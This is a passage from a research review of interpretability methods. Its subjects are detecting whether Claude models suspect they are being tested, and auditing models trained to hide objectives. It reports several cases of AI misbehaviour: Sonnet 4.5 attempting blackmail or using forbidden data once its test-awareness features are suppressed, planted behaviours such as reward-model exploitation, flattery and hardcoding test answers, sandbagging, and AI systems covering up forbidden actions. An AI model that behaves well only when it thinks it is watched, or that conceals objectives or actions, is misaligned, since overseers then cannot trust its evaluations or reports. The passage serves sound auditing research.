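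Nobody can observe directly whether Claude suspects a test, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to make suspicion more or less likely:

| Manipulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare evaluations with real use | Awareness above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, 7 of which had no spoken awareness |
| Steer towards or away from test awareness | Awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations tested |
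| Rewrite prompts to be more realistic | Awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations tested |

The grader flagged two of the 50 real transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as a rough noise level. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives figures of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, 16% for a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and below 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

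The steering vector was the difference between activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and activations on a similar prompt without that statement. For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the evaluation prompts, for example turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who wanted help with results from their lab. Several of the differences after rewriting were small enough to be noise.

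The percentages are useful for comparisons but don't measure how strongly Claude suspects a test. They also depend on the rule that one flagged text is enough. If the grader wrongly flagged one text in a thousand, and these errors were independent, then checking 50 texts per transcript would flag

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of transcripts by mistake.

In the blackmail test, the only evaluation where Claude mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, the NLA detected less awareness than Claude expressed. One reason is that the remark takes up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. If 1% of tokens produced NLA texts that mentioned a test, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of them only about 40% of the time. Sampling doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because even the NLA texts for tokens right next to the remark did not mention a test.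 An NLA can therefore miss suspicion that is plain from the transcript, so a low reading doesn't show that the model is unsuspecting.

Reading the activations at more tokens would take a lot of compute, since each token requires generating hundreds more. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped reveal when a model had an internal signal that it was making things up, because that signal was present throughout the invented passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at one position and the averaging diluted them.

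### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. Successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but the text could still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine an NLA text whose first part states that the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and whose second part states that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor, deleting the second doesn't change the score. Replacing the second part with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

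The results on deleted claims fit this objection. False claims related to the subject mattered more to reconstruction than unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right activation, whether or not the claim is true. The results also cover only claims about the input, so they don't show how often NLA texts are right about the model's reasoning, which is what an auditor most wants to know.

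The objection is weaker against the experiments that don't rely on reconstruction. In the calculator case, the NLA text described the model's process, and an attribution graph confirmed the description. The texts about Russian led the researchers to faulty training data they had not known about. These cases show that NLA texts can describe a process correctly, although other methods were needed to confirm that they did. Changing "reward" to "penalty" also changed Claude's behaviour in the predicted direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that the vector may have acted like an added instruction. If so, the experiment shows that the state influences the choice of number, but not whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the task or a tendency towards a particular answer.

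The objection matters most for test awareness. According to Šekrst and Geld, all three manipulations would have the same effects if the NLA were detecting artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark. For example, one text counted as evidence of test awareness described a problem as consistent with the format of SWE-bench. Rewriting the chemistry question made it more realistic but also removed its exam format. The steering result is harder to explain by format alone, because the evaluation prompts stayed the same and the vector came from a statement about testing. But that vector could still represent artificiality more generally. There is good evidence that Opus 4.6 represents something that distinguishes tests from real use, but weaker evidence that this amounts to a belief that it is being tested.

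Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree about the limits of the score, and they treat NLA texts as sources of hypotheses to check with other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are least available for hidden beliefs and deception, which are the main things the tool was built to detect. They propose reporting the identifying and descriptive parts of each text separately, and editing the descriptive part to see whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rhyme experiment, and test whether the description predicts the effect. They also suggest treating the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for claims that can't be checked.

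### Removing the suspicion from Claude Sonnet 4.5

The NLA study left open whether test awareness makes Claude behave better, but experiments on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, addressed this. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes SAE features that, over the course of training, became more active on prompts designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. One represented "fake or suspicious content". When the researchers suppressed features of this kind, Claude less often mentioned being tested and generally misbehaved more.

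In one scenario, Claude had to train a model for a competition and had access to user data marked "DO NOT USE". It normally refused to use it, but when the "fake or suspicious content" feature was suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Even with such features suppressed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave more than Anthropic's previous models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

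Suppressing a feature doesn't show how much it matters in normal operation. To find out, the researchers collected 1,000 responses to 100 tempting prompts from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, without changing any activations. Among responses that never mentioned a test, the features predicted misbehaviour better than chance but only weakly, so most of the variation between responses had other causes.

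Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens on Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the prompt, before Claude had written anything. The researchers then removed the lens directions for these and related words, such as "simulation" and "experiment", from the model's middle layers:

| | Original model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
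| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

This is close to the kind of check Šekrst and Geld ask for, since the researchers changed the state and observed the model's behaviour. The list included words for both tests and artificial things in general, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two the directions represent. Removing the directions led to blackmail, and that finding may matter more than the distinction for predicting what Claude will do.

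Claude still refused in most responses after the removal, usually because it considered blackmail wrong, so the result does not imply that it behaves well only to pass tests. The system card points out that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, without any strategic deception. The original record of 0 in 180 made Claude look safer than it was, but suspicion of a test was only one reason for its refusals.

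## Several methods tried on a model with a hidden objective

Nobody can look up whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested, so any reading of that suspicion is hard to confirm. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) avoided this kind of problem by training a model to pursue an objective they chose and to hide it. They then held an auditing game, in which teams that did not know the objective had to find it. Researchers have since used the same model to compare interpretability methods by whether they help an investigator find the objective.

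### How the model got its objective

The model in the game is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose objective is to produce whatever it predicts a reward model will score highly, whether or not this helps the user. A reward model is a separate network that scores a language model's responses during training, in place of human raters. It makes mistakes, so some responses score well without being good.

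Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two training stages. The text for the first stage included invented documents about a nonexistent research paper attributed to a group at the University of Oxford. The fictional paper lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others could do damage, such as an aversion to telling users to visit a doctor. In the second stage, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 biases and to conceal this.

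An auditor can notice some of these quirks by talking to the model, for example by asking for recipes and finding chocolate in dishes that don't normally contain it. To win the game, though, the auditor has to find the quirks' common cause, which is that the model has learned about errors in reward models and exploits them.

### Human teams and the first auditing agents

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in the early audits depended crucially on access to the training data. That data contained the documents about the Oxford paper, so anyone who found them had a written description of the biases.

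Human audits are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the model's hidden objective cannot audit it again and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore introduced an AI agent that does the audit. The agent can talk to the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to guess that the model recommends bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model.

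A single agent won 13% of the time, often because it became fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ agents wins would be

$$1 - 0.87^n$$

which is 43% for four agents and 75% for ten. So unless "many" meant only a handful, the agents were probably making the same mistakes as one another, or the system that combined their findings sometimes passed over the right one.

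Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. The main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits activations into features. Agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest two explanations. The SAE may have worked as an indirect way to search the data. If the passages that most strongly activate a feature come from the Oxford documents, reading them to label the feature is much like finding the documents. Alternatively, an SAE may learn only concepts that are common in its own training text, so it has no feature for reward-model bias when the documents are left out. Either way, the result is discouraging for an auditor who doesn't already have text that reveals the hidden objective.

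### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could do better. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that excluded the invented documents, and both read the same layer, just before the middle of the network. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original auditing game. Another model judged whether each final report identified the common cause.

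| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the cause | No reliable improvement |
| Data from every stage | Agents found the cause more often | No reliable improvement |
| First-stage data only | No benefit | No reliable improvement |

In a typical win without training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then ran the NLA over the response. Some of the texts attributed the behaviour to "known reward model biases" or used similar wording. These descriptions appeared most often at the token that introduces the assistant's turn. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. The chocolate feature may well have been accurate, but it described only one quirk, and the agent had to find what the quirks have in common.

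The NLA connected a quirk the agent had already noticed to the common cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found.

The choice of layer also mattered. NLAs trained about two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, so their texts had the same gap as the SAE's features. The researchers knew to use an earlier layer because Lindsey and colleagues had already used a different SAE to find a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack this information and might need to train NLAs at several layers, which takes a lot of compute.

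It is also unclear how much of the answer came from the activations. The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the Oxford study, even though its later training text never mentioned it. It sometimes named the study, even on prompts unrelated to any bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training drew out knowledge the model already had, and they acknowledge that an NLA could in principle infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

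The layer result is some evidence against pure recall, since an NLA with the same knowledge should have been able to mention reward models at the later layer too. Feeding the NLA activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku would be a more direct check. Ruling out recall matters a great deal for the claim that the model was representing reward-model bias when it added the chocolate, though it may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model is hiding.

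### When plain search wins

The last row of the table shows that a tool's value depends strongly on what else the agent can do. Agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than agents that could search everything. The agents seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched the data from those stages when they had it. With only the first-stage data, they often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as almost a distraction in this condition.

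Searching training data is a sensible way to audit a model, and it can find causes that no one would guess from the model's behaviour. But it only reveals what the model could have learned, so an auditor would still have to test the model's behaviour or look inside it to find out what it does. For example, if someone trained a model on the invented documents but skipped the second stage, a search would find the same documents whether or not the model exploited any of the biases.

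### The Jacobian lens on the same model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the Jacobian lens at the start of this model's responses to three kinds of prompt. Some had nothing to do with the biases ("What is 17 times 23?"), some invited a quirk (a request for a banana bread recipe), and some asked the model about itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words for all three kinds, most often for the prompts that invited a quirk. Neither word appeared for a similar model without the objective. The logit lens showed neither word, even on the model with the objective.

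This is a striking result for such a simple tool, but the researchers knew which two words to count. Most of the top words were like "ai", "chat" and "assistant". An auditor who did not know the answer would have to pick "reward" and "bias" out of the list and work out what they meant together.

The words might also reflect what the model had read more than what it was trying to do. The same study examined a different model, which learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its developers trained it first on documents that described ways of cheating, then with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. After training on the documents alone, the lens already showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" on ordinary coding requests. The signal became stronger once the model learned to cheat and weaker after safety training, so it seems to track the model's behaviour to some extent.

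The researchers also gave lens readouts to an auditing agent, which had to assess 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts, including the rabbit couplet and the rigged calculator from the previous section. The agent scored about as well with the lens as with an NLA on four of the six. On the transcript where Claude replied in Russian to an English message, it scored 6.0 out of 10 with the lens and 9.9 with the NLA. One claim was that Claude had represented the user as Russian before the message mentioned vodka. The lens showed nothing specific to Russian that early, so the agent judged the claim false.

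That counted as a mistake because the correct answers came from the NLA study. The scoring therefore favours NLAs, and an agent that used the lens could lose points for contradicting an incorrect NLA result. In this case, however, other evidence, including faulty training examples, supports the NLA's explanation of the language switch.

In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda thinks the lens could become a standard tool for auditors, partly because it is easier to make than an SAE or an NLA. He would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, but adds that the same is true of basically every existing interpretability technique.

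### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A tool that works on one model may fail on another, so AuditBench provides 56 models for testing tools, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on example conversations and others on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of the model keeping its secret or those examples plus a penalty for confessing.

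The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model. These are some of its success rates:

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of a response, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
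| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the model produce text outside its usual role as an assistant, where it may reveal things it has learned not to disclose. None of them examines the model's internals. The helper model mattered a great deal because it ran many varied prompts and gave all the results to the auditor. When the auditor wrote its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

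Tools that use activations did best on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model.

On the hardest group of models, which were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. If dangerous models are more like this group, the high scores on document-trained models are weak evidence of how well auditors would do.

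Some individual results were better than the averages. With chat alone, the auditor identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. With SAE features it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two of the tools that don't use activations.

### A useful tool and an agent that can use it

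A tool can score low in AuditBench even when it gives useful information, because the auditor may fail to act on it. On the model that writes test answers into its code, the SAE revealed a directly relevant feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general coding questions and never found the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A person or a stronger agent with the same features might have succeeded.

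Other tools hurt the audit by producing false leads. Steering models towards honesty often made them falsely confess to misbehaviour. The auditor noticed that the steered and unsteered answers differed and spent its limited effort investigating these confessions.

An audit therefore tests the tool, the way it presents its results, and the agent's ability to follow them up, all in combination. A company deciding how to check a model before release needs to know how well that combination works. The audit is much less useful for deciding whether an explanation is faithful, because the agent may ignore an accurate description or happen to ask the right question after reading an inaccurate one.

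Practical success has one advantage over the tests in earlier sections, such as reconstruction scores and labels written by another model. The researchers planted the objective, so they can check whether an explanation is correct and not merely convincing.

### What counts as a win

Researchers still have to decide which findings deserve credit. For the NLA study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with the grading rules from the earlier agent study. They thought these rules gave too little credit to auditors who learned about the objective from the model's activations instead of its training data, so they added a clause. They adjusted the rules until the grader agreed with two researchers on 22 reports, and made no changes after that. The added clause is reasonable because the old rules would have been unfair to any tool that works without training data. But it also favors the kind of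 evidence that an NLA produces, which makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones.

In AuditBench, the auditor submits ten guesses and succeeds if any one is right. Wrong guesses don't lower its score, but in a real investigation someone would have to follow up on each of them. A tool that encourages a wide range of guesses could therefore score well without being very accurate.

Testing auditors on harmless models as well would reveal false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of this kind. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs were not trained to hide their behavior, so this was an easier problem than the auditing game.

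### Planted and natural objectives

In the auditing game, the invented documents describe the hidden objective explicitly, listing the biases and calling them biases. An objective that emerged gradually during reinforcement learning might not be described anywhere. Search would then have nothing so obvious to find, and an NLA might have no ready-made phrase for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related worry that a model may be unable to put into words some of its internal information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

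Planted behaviours may also be easier to find because narrow fine-tuning seems to change a small and readable part of a model's representations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence for this from research in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning could infer the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. Behaviour that developed over a long and varied training run might not leave such a clear trace.

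Planted behaviours can also make interpretability look less useful than it is. Many in AuditBench, such as flattery, are visible in ordinary conversation, which favours tools that only prompt the model. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an auditing game about sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Auditors who could only prompt the sandbagging models failed to identify them.

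NLAs have helped explain a few problems that nobody planted. In one, Claude unexpectedly replied in Russian. In another, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that an answer was 24 but kept writing 48. Researchers traced both faults to training data. These successes are better evidence that a tool will help in real audits than another success on a planted objective would be. But both faults were obvious in the model's output, and Claude had not learned to hide them.

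## Whether one method could give a complete account

Every method so far has left something out. Attribution graphs don't explain attention, for example, and the Jacobian lens covers only a small part of a model's activations. Better tools may fill some of these gaps, but whether one tool could fill all of them depends on what counts as a complete account.

### What "complete" could mean

A complete account could mean one that predicts every output, identifies every cause, covers every input, or is the only explanation that fits the evidence.

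Anyone who has a model's weights can predict every output by running the model, but reading the weights doesn't explain those outputs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes what people see inside these systems as "vast matrices of billions of numbers". An explanation has to be far shorter than the weights for a person to follow it, and anything it leaves out may affect some output.

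Listing every cause is difficult because some components usually have little effect. The backup heads in GPT-2 small contribute little to choosing the right name until someone removes the name mover heads. A list of what normally produces the answer would therefore omit most of the backup heads' role. Adding everything that could produce the answer would cover that role but also include parts that did almost nothing.

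Most methods also explain one prompt, or a sample of prompts, at a time. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of a few dozen words, while modern models' chains of thought run to thousands of words. Compact proofs cover every input, but their guarantees weaken quickly as the explanation gets simpler.

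An explanation that works on ordinary text may fail on unusual text. In response to Goodfire's results on neurons, testingthewaters asked which documents they came from and suggested trying the explanations on gibberish, jailbreaks and random patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The post also proposes testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

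### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

More than one explanation of a network can be right about every input. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts these explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

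There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One program checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

| Inputs | At least one | Not both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
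| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two programs always give the same output, but their intermediate values differ, so they make different claims about what happens inside the network.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by running each possible part of the network with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. On average, a circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations, or about 45,500 across all the circuits.

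A neuron can have several interpretations as a logic gate because its activation can take more than two values, while a gate's output can take only two. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if every activation above 0.5 counts as 1, and AND if only activations above 1.5 do.

The researchers also searched in the other direction, starting with the two programs in the table and looking for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions and kept it only if the network always responded as the program predicted. They found 159 such matches, with some for each program. They counted 56 programs of this kind that compute XOR, so testing the others might have found more matches.

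As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with programs. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

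The largest counts probably overstate the disagreement. A neuron that adds its inputs carries enough information for both OR and AND. These two interpretations describe the same fact, and they compete only because the researchers required an explanation made of logic gates. The circuit search also tested only whether a circuit could compute XOR on its own. Wang and colleagues used a completeness test on GPT-2 that removes parts from both the circuit and the full model, and this test might reject many of the 85 circuits. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed a strict causal test and still supported two different programs.

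Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept more than one explanation. If a single explanation is needed, they doubt that choosing the simplest is enough, since it is hard to justify rejecting a completely different explanation because it contains one more neuron. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out.

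The relaxed view works well for XOR because there are only four input combinations, and every surviving explanation is right about all four. But nobody can test a language model on every input. Two explanations that match on every prompt tested so far may differ on the next one, so an auditor who needs to predict a model's behaviour in a new situation has a practical reason to care which is right.

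### A flexible enough map fits any program

Causal abstraction depends on a map between a program's variables and a network's activations. The three-digit network from the first section shows how much the choice of map matters. Its hidden units are $A = x+y$, $B = x+y+z$ and $C = z$, and it outputs $B$. Overwriting $A$ refuted the hypothesis that the network adds $x$ and $y$, then adds $z$.

Suppose the analyst now looks for $x+y$ in a combination of the other two units:

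$$S = B - C \qquad \text{so that} \qquad B = S + C$$

On the input 1, 2, 3, both $S$ and $C$ are 3. On 4, 5, 6, $S$ is 9. If we copy this 9 into the first run and hold $C$ at 3, $B$ becomes 9 + 3 = 12 and the network outputs 12, as the two-step program predicts. The two-step program now passes this test for every pair of inputs. But the network still adds all three digits at once, and the second addition happens only in the analyst's formula for $B$.

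An analyst using distributed alignment search, the standard way to train such maps, would still reject the explanation, because the method allows only perpendicular directions and no set of them gives the right output for every pair of inputs. Whether the explanation is accepted therefore depends on which maps the analyst allows.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an arbitrarily powerful map can match any neural network to any algorithm. This is possible even if the network performs none of the algorithm's steps, because the map can identify the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and set new activations that make the rest of the network produce the algorithm's output. For this to work, different inputs must produce different activations, and the rest of the network must be able to produce the required outputs.

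Most researchers avoid this problem by assuming that networks represent features as directions and using linear maps. Where that assumption fails, a linear map will miss a variable that the network uses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that without this assumption, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match. Causal abstraction can therefore support a claim about an algorithm only when combined with a claim about how the network encodes information.

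As with probes, researchers can use an untrained network for comparison and check whether an equally flexible map also matches the program to it.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotional situations. With so many measurements, some will match the situations by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

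*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem in a more serious form. Researchers have used saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction to produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A statistical correction like the one missing from the salmon study removes some of these false findings, but others are much too strong to be due to chance. These stronger findings arise because even a random network preserves a lot of information about its input.

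The paper's basic remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and use the results as a baseline. Suppose a probe on a trained network is right 85% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. If probes on 99 randomised copies score between 76% and 80%, the trained network ranks first out of 100, so its advantage is unlikely to be a fluke. But that advantage is only 5 to 9 points, compared with 35 points over guessing. When the researchers applied a test of this kind to probes, some findings disappeared and others shrank substantially.

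Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to help find where a finding comes from, or compare the finished model with a version saved partway through training to help find when it appeared.

Comparison with a randomised network cannot help researchers choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network well. The paper gives two reasons why more than one explanation may fit. With probes and attribution scores, many explanations can fit the same observations, and researchers can reduce the number by allowing only simple ones. With ablations and circuit searches, the network may contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers then need more targeted interventions, such as holding GPT-2's backup heads fixed while they patch the name movers.

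The paper also proposes treating every explanation as a simplified model of the network. Researchers would state which questions they want to use the simplified model to answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. An account could then be complete only for a particular set of questions. For example, a perfect set of attribution scores could show everything that happens when one pixel changes without explaining how the network detects a horse.

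### Different levels and real contradictions

If methods answer different questions, it is natural to see them as complementary. Anthropic, for example, calls natural language autoencoders (NLAs) "a powerful complement to existing interpretability techniques". The classic argument for combining explanations comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which to explain a system that processes information:

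- The **computational** level is what the system computes and why.
- The **algorithmic** level is how it represents the information and what steps it takes.
- The **implementational** level is which physical parts carry out those steps.

The modular addition network can be described as finding a remainder, as rotating points around circles, or as particular weights and neurons that do the rotating. All three descriptions can be true at once.

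However, researchers can also use "different levels" to excuse accounts that conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different computations. In practice, a good way to find out is to ask what each account predicts for the same experiment. Several pairs from earlier sections show how the answers can differ:

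| Two accounts | What they predict | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT represents the board; many local rules work out who owns each disc | Changing a disc in the representation changes the predicted moves, which fits both | Different levels |
| Ten features track the character count; a curve tracks it | The same line breaks | Two descriptions of the same activations |
| A network uses the clock algorithm; it uses the pizza algorithm | Different effects of $a-b$ on the right answer's logit | Contradiction |
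| Claude adds along separate paths; Claude carries the one | Different effects on the tens digit when someone disrupts the last-digit path | Contradiction |

Sometimes neither of two contradictory accounts is clearly correct, since a network can resemble the pizza algorithm at the MLP's input and the clock algorithm at its output. The difficulty is different in the XOR network, whose two programs contradict each other about the intermediate steps but both passed every intervention.

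Methods can also give conflicting answers to the same factual question. In the blackmail test, the NLA sometimes missed suspicion that Claude had put in writing. Appealing to different levels of analysis cannot reconcile the NLA's texts with Claude's own words, because both concern whether Claude suspected a test at that moment. Using several methods is still worthwhile in such a case because one can expose another's mistake, not because each supplies part of the truth.

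### Full reverse engineering and the pragmatic turn

Early researchers in mechanistic interpretability wanted to translate a network into something like readable source code. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues hoped this would explain known safety problems and help researchers anticipate new ones, including in models not yet built.

Cammarata thinks the prospects for this are far better than he had feared. If most neurons are already understandable, researchers can study a network's own parts directly and use AI agents to run large-scale experiments on them. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

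Clear neurons would remove one source of disagreement, because analysts would no longer have to choose among dictionaries of different sizes, but they would not guarantee a unique explanation. The XOR network had thousands of explanations, even though it had only six hidden neurons, all fully visible.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders have a persistent approximation error. Models often compensate for ablations, which makes the results hard to interpret. Important behaviour also increasingly involves long conversations, randomly sampled text and tool use, so an explanation of one pass through the network covers only a small part of that behaviour. The team does not rule out that the ambitious approach could work, and calls it "one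 bet among several".

The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are problems researchers can test today as stand-ins for a more distant goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0% on existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector for test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little about how the model recognised tests.

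Critics worry that this approach discourages valuable research. One commenter on the post argues that the most important scientific discoveries rarely have a foreseeable use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, but that researchers judge both by the same scores. It concludes that the work that continues is whatever scored well, whether or not it produced understanding.

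The Google DeepMind team partly anticipated this complaint, since it counts tests of understanding as proxy tasks, such as finding a planted objective or predicting the result of a new intervention. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the team's approach but raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that the team does not explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. The team recommends checking regularly, and gives the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions. But researchers can only check for a failure they have already thought of, and a deeper understanding of the model might reveal it.

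Anthropic's interpretability team also changed direction. It had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now focuses more on work likely to help safety within 18 months, and on new ways to describe a model's cognition "at different levels of abstraction". One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents usually want to know what the model was thinking when it acted, or what in the context led it to act. They can answer these questions without a complete account of the network, although they still need to know whether their answers are right.

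### Models designed to be interpretable

Another option is to train a model so that an explanation is part of how it works. In 2025, the Google DeepMind team saw no sign that this would become cheap enough for the most advanced models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs give evidence in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that the cost may be manageable. They trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that must express its state partly in named concepts before producing an output.

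To get the concepts, the researchers had a labelling system extract tags from millions of documents and merge them into more than 33,000 concepts, which it then used to label over a trillion tokens of text. The model's concept module sits between the transformer layers and the unembedding matrix. It writes the final state as a sum of concept directions $e_i$, each with a strength $c_i$, and a remainder $r$ that the named concepts do not cover. The logit for a token $y$, whose row in the unembedding matrix is $W_y$, is then also a sum:

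$$\ell_y = \sum_i c_i\,(e_i \cdot W_y) + r \cdot W_y$$

If two concepts contribute 2 and 1 to a logit and the remainder contributes 0.5, the logit is exactly 3.5. The model itself uses these concepts to calculate its output, so changing a concept's strength also directly steers the model. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, only approximates the activations it describes.

Steerling-8B also avoids the arbitrary baselines of ordinary input attribution. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens. A hidden token is a natural baseline for missing information because hidden tokens are common in the model's training.

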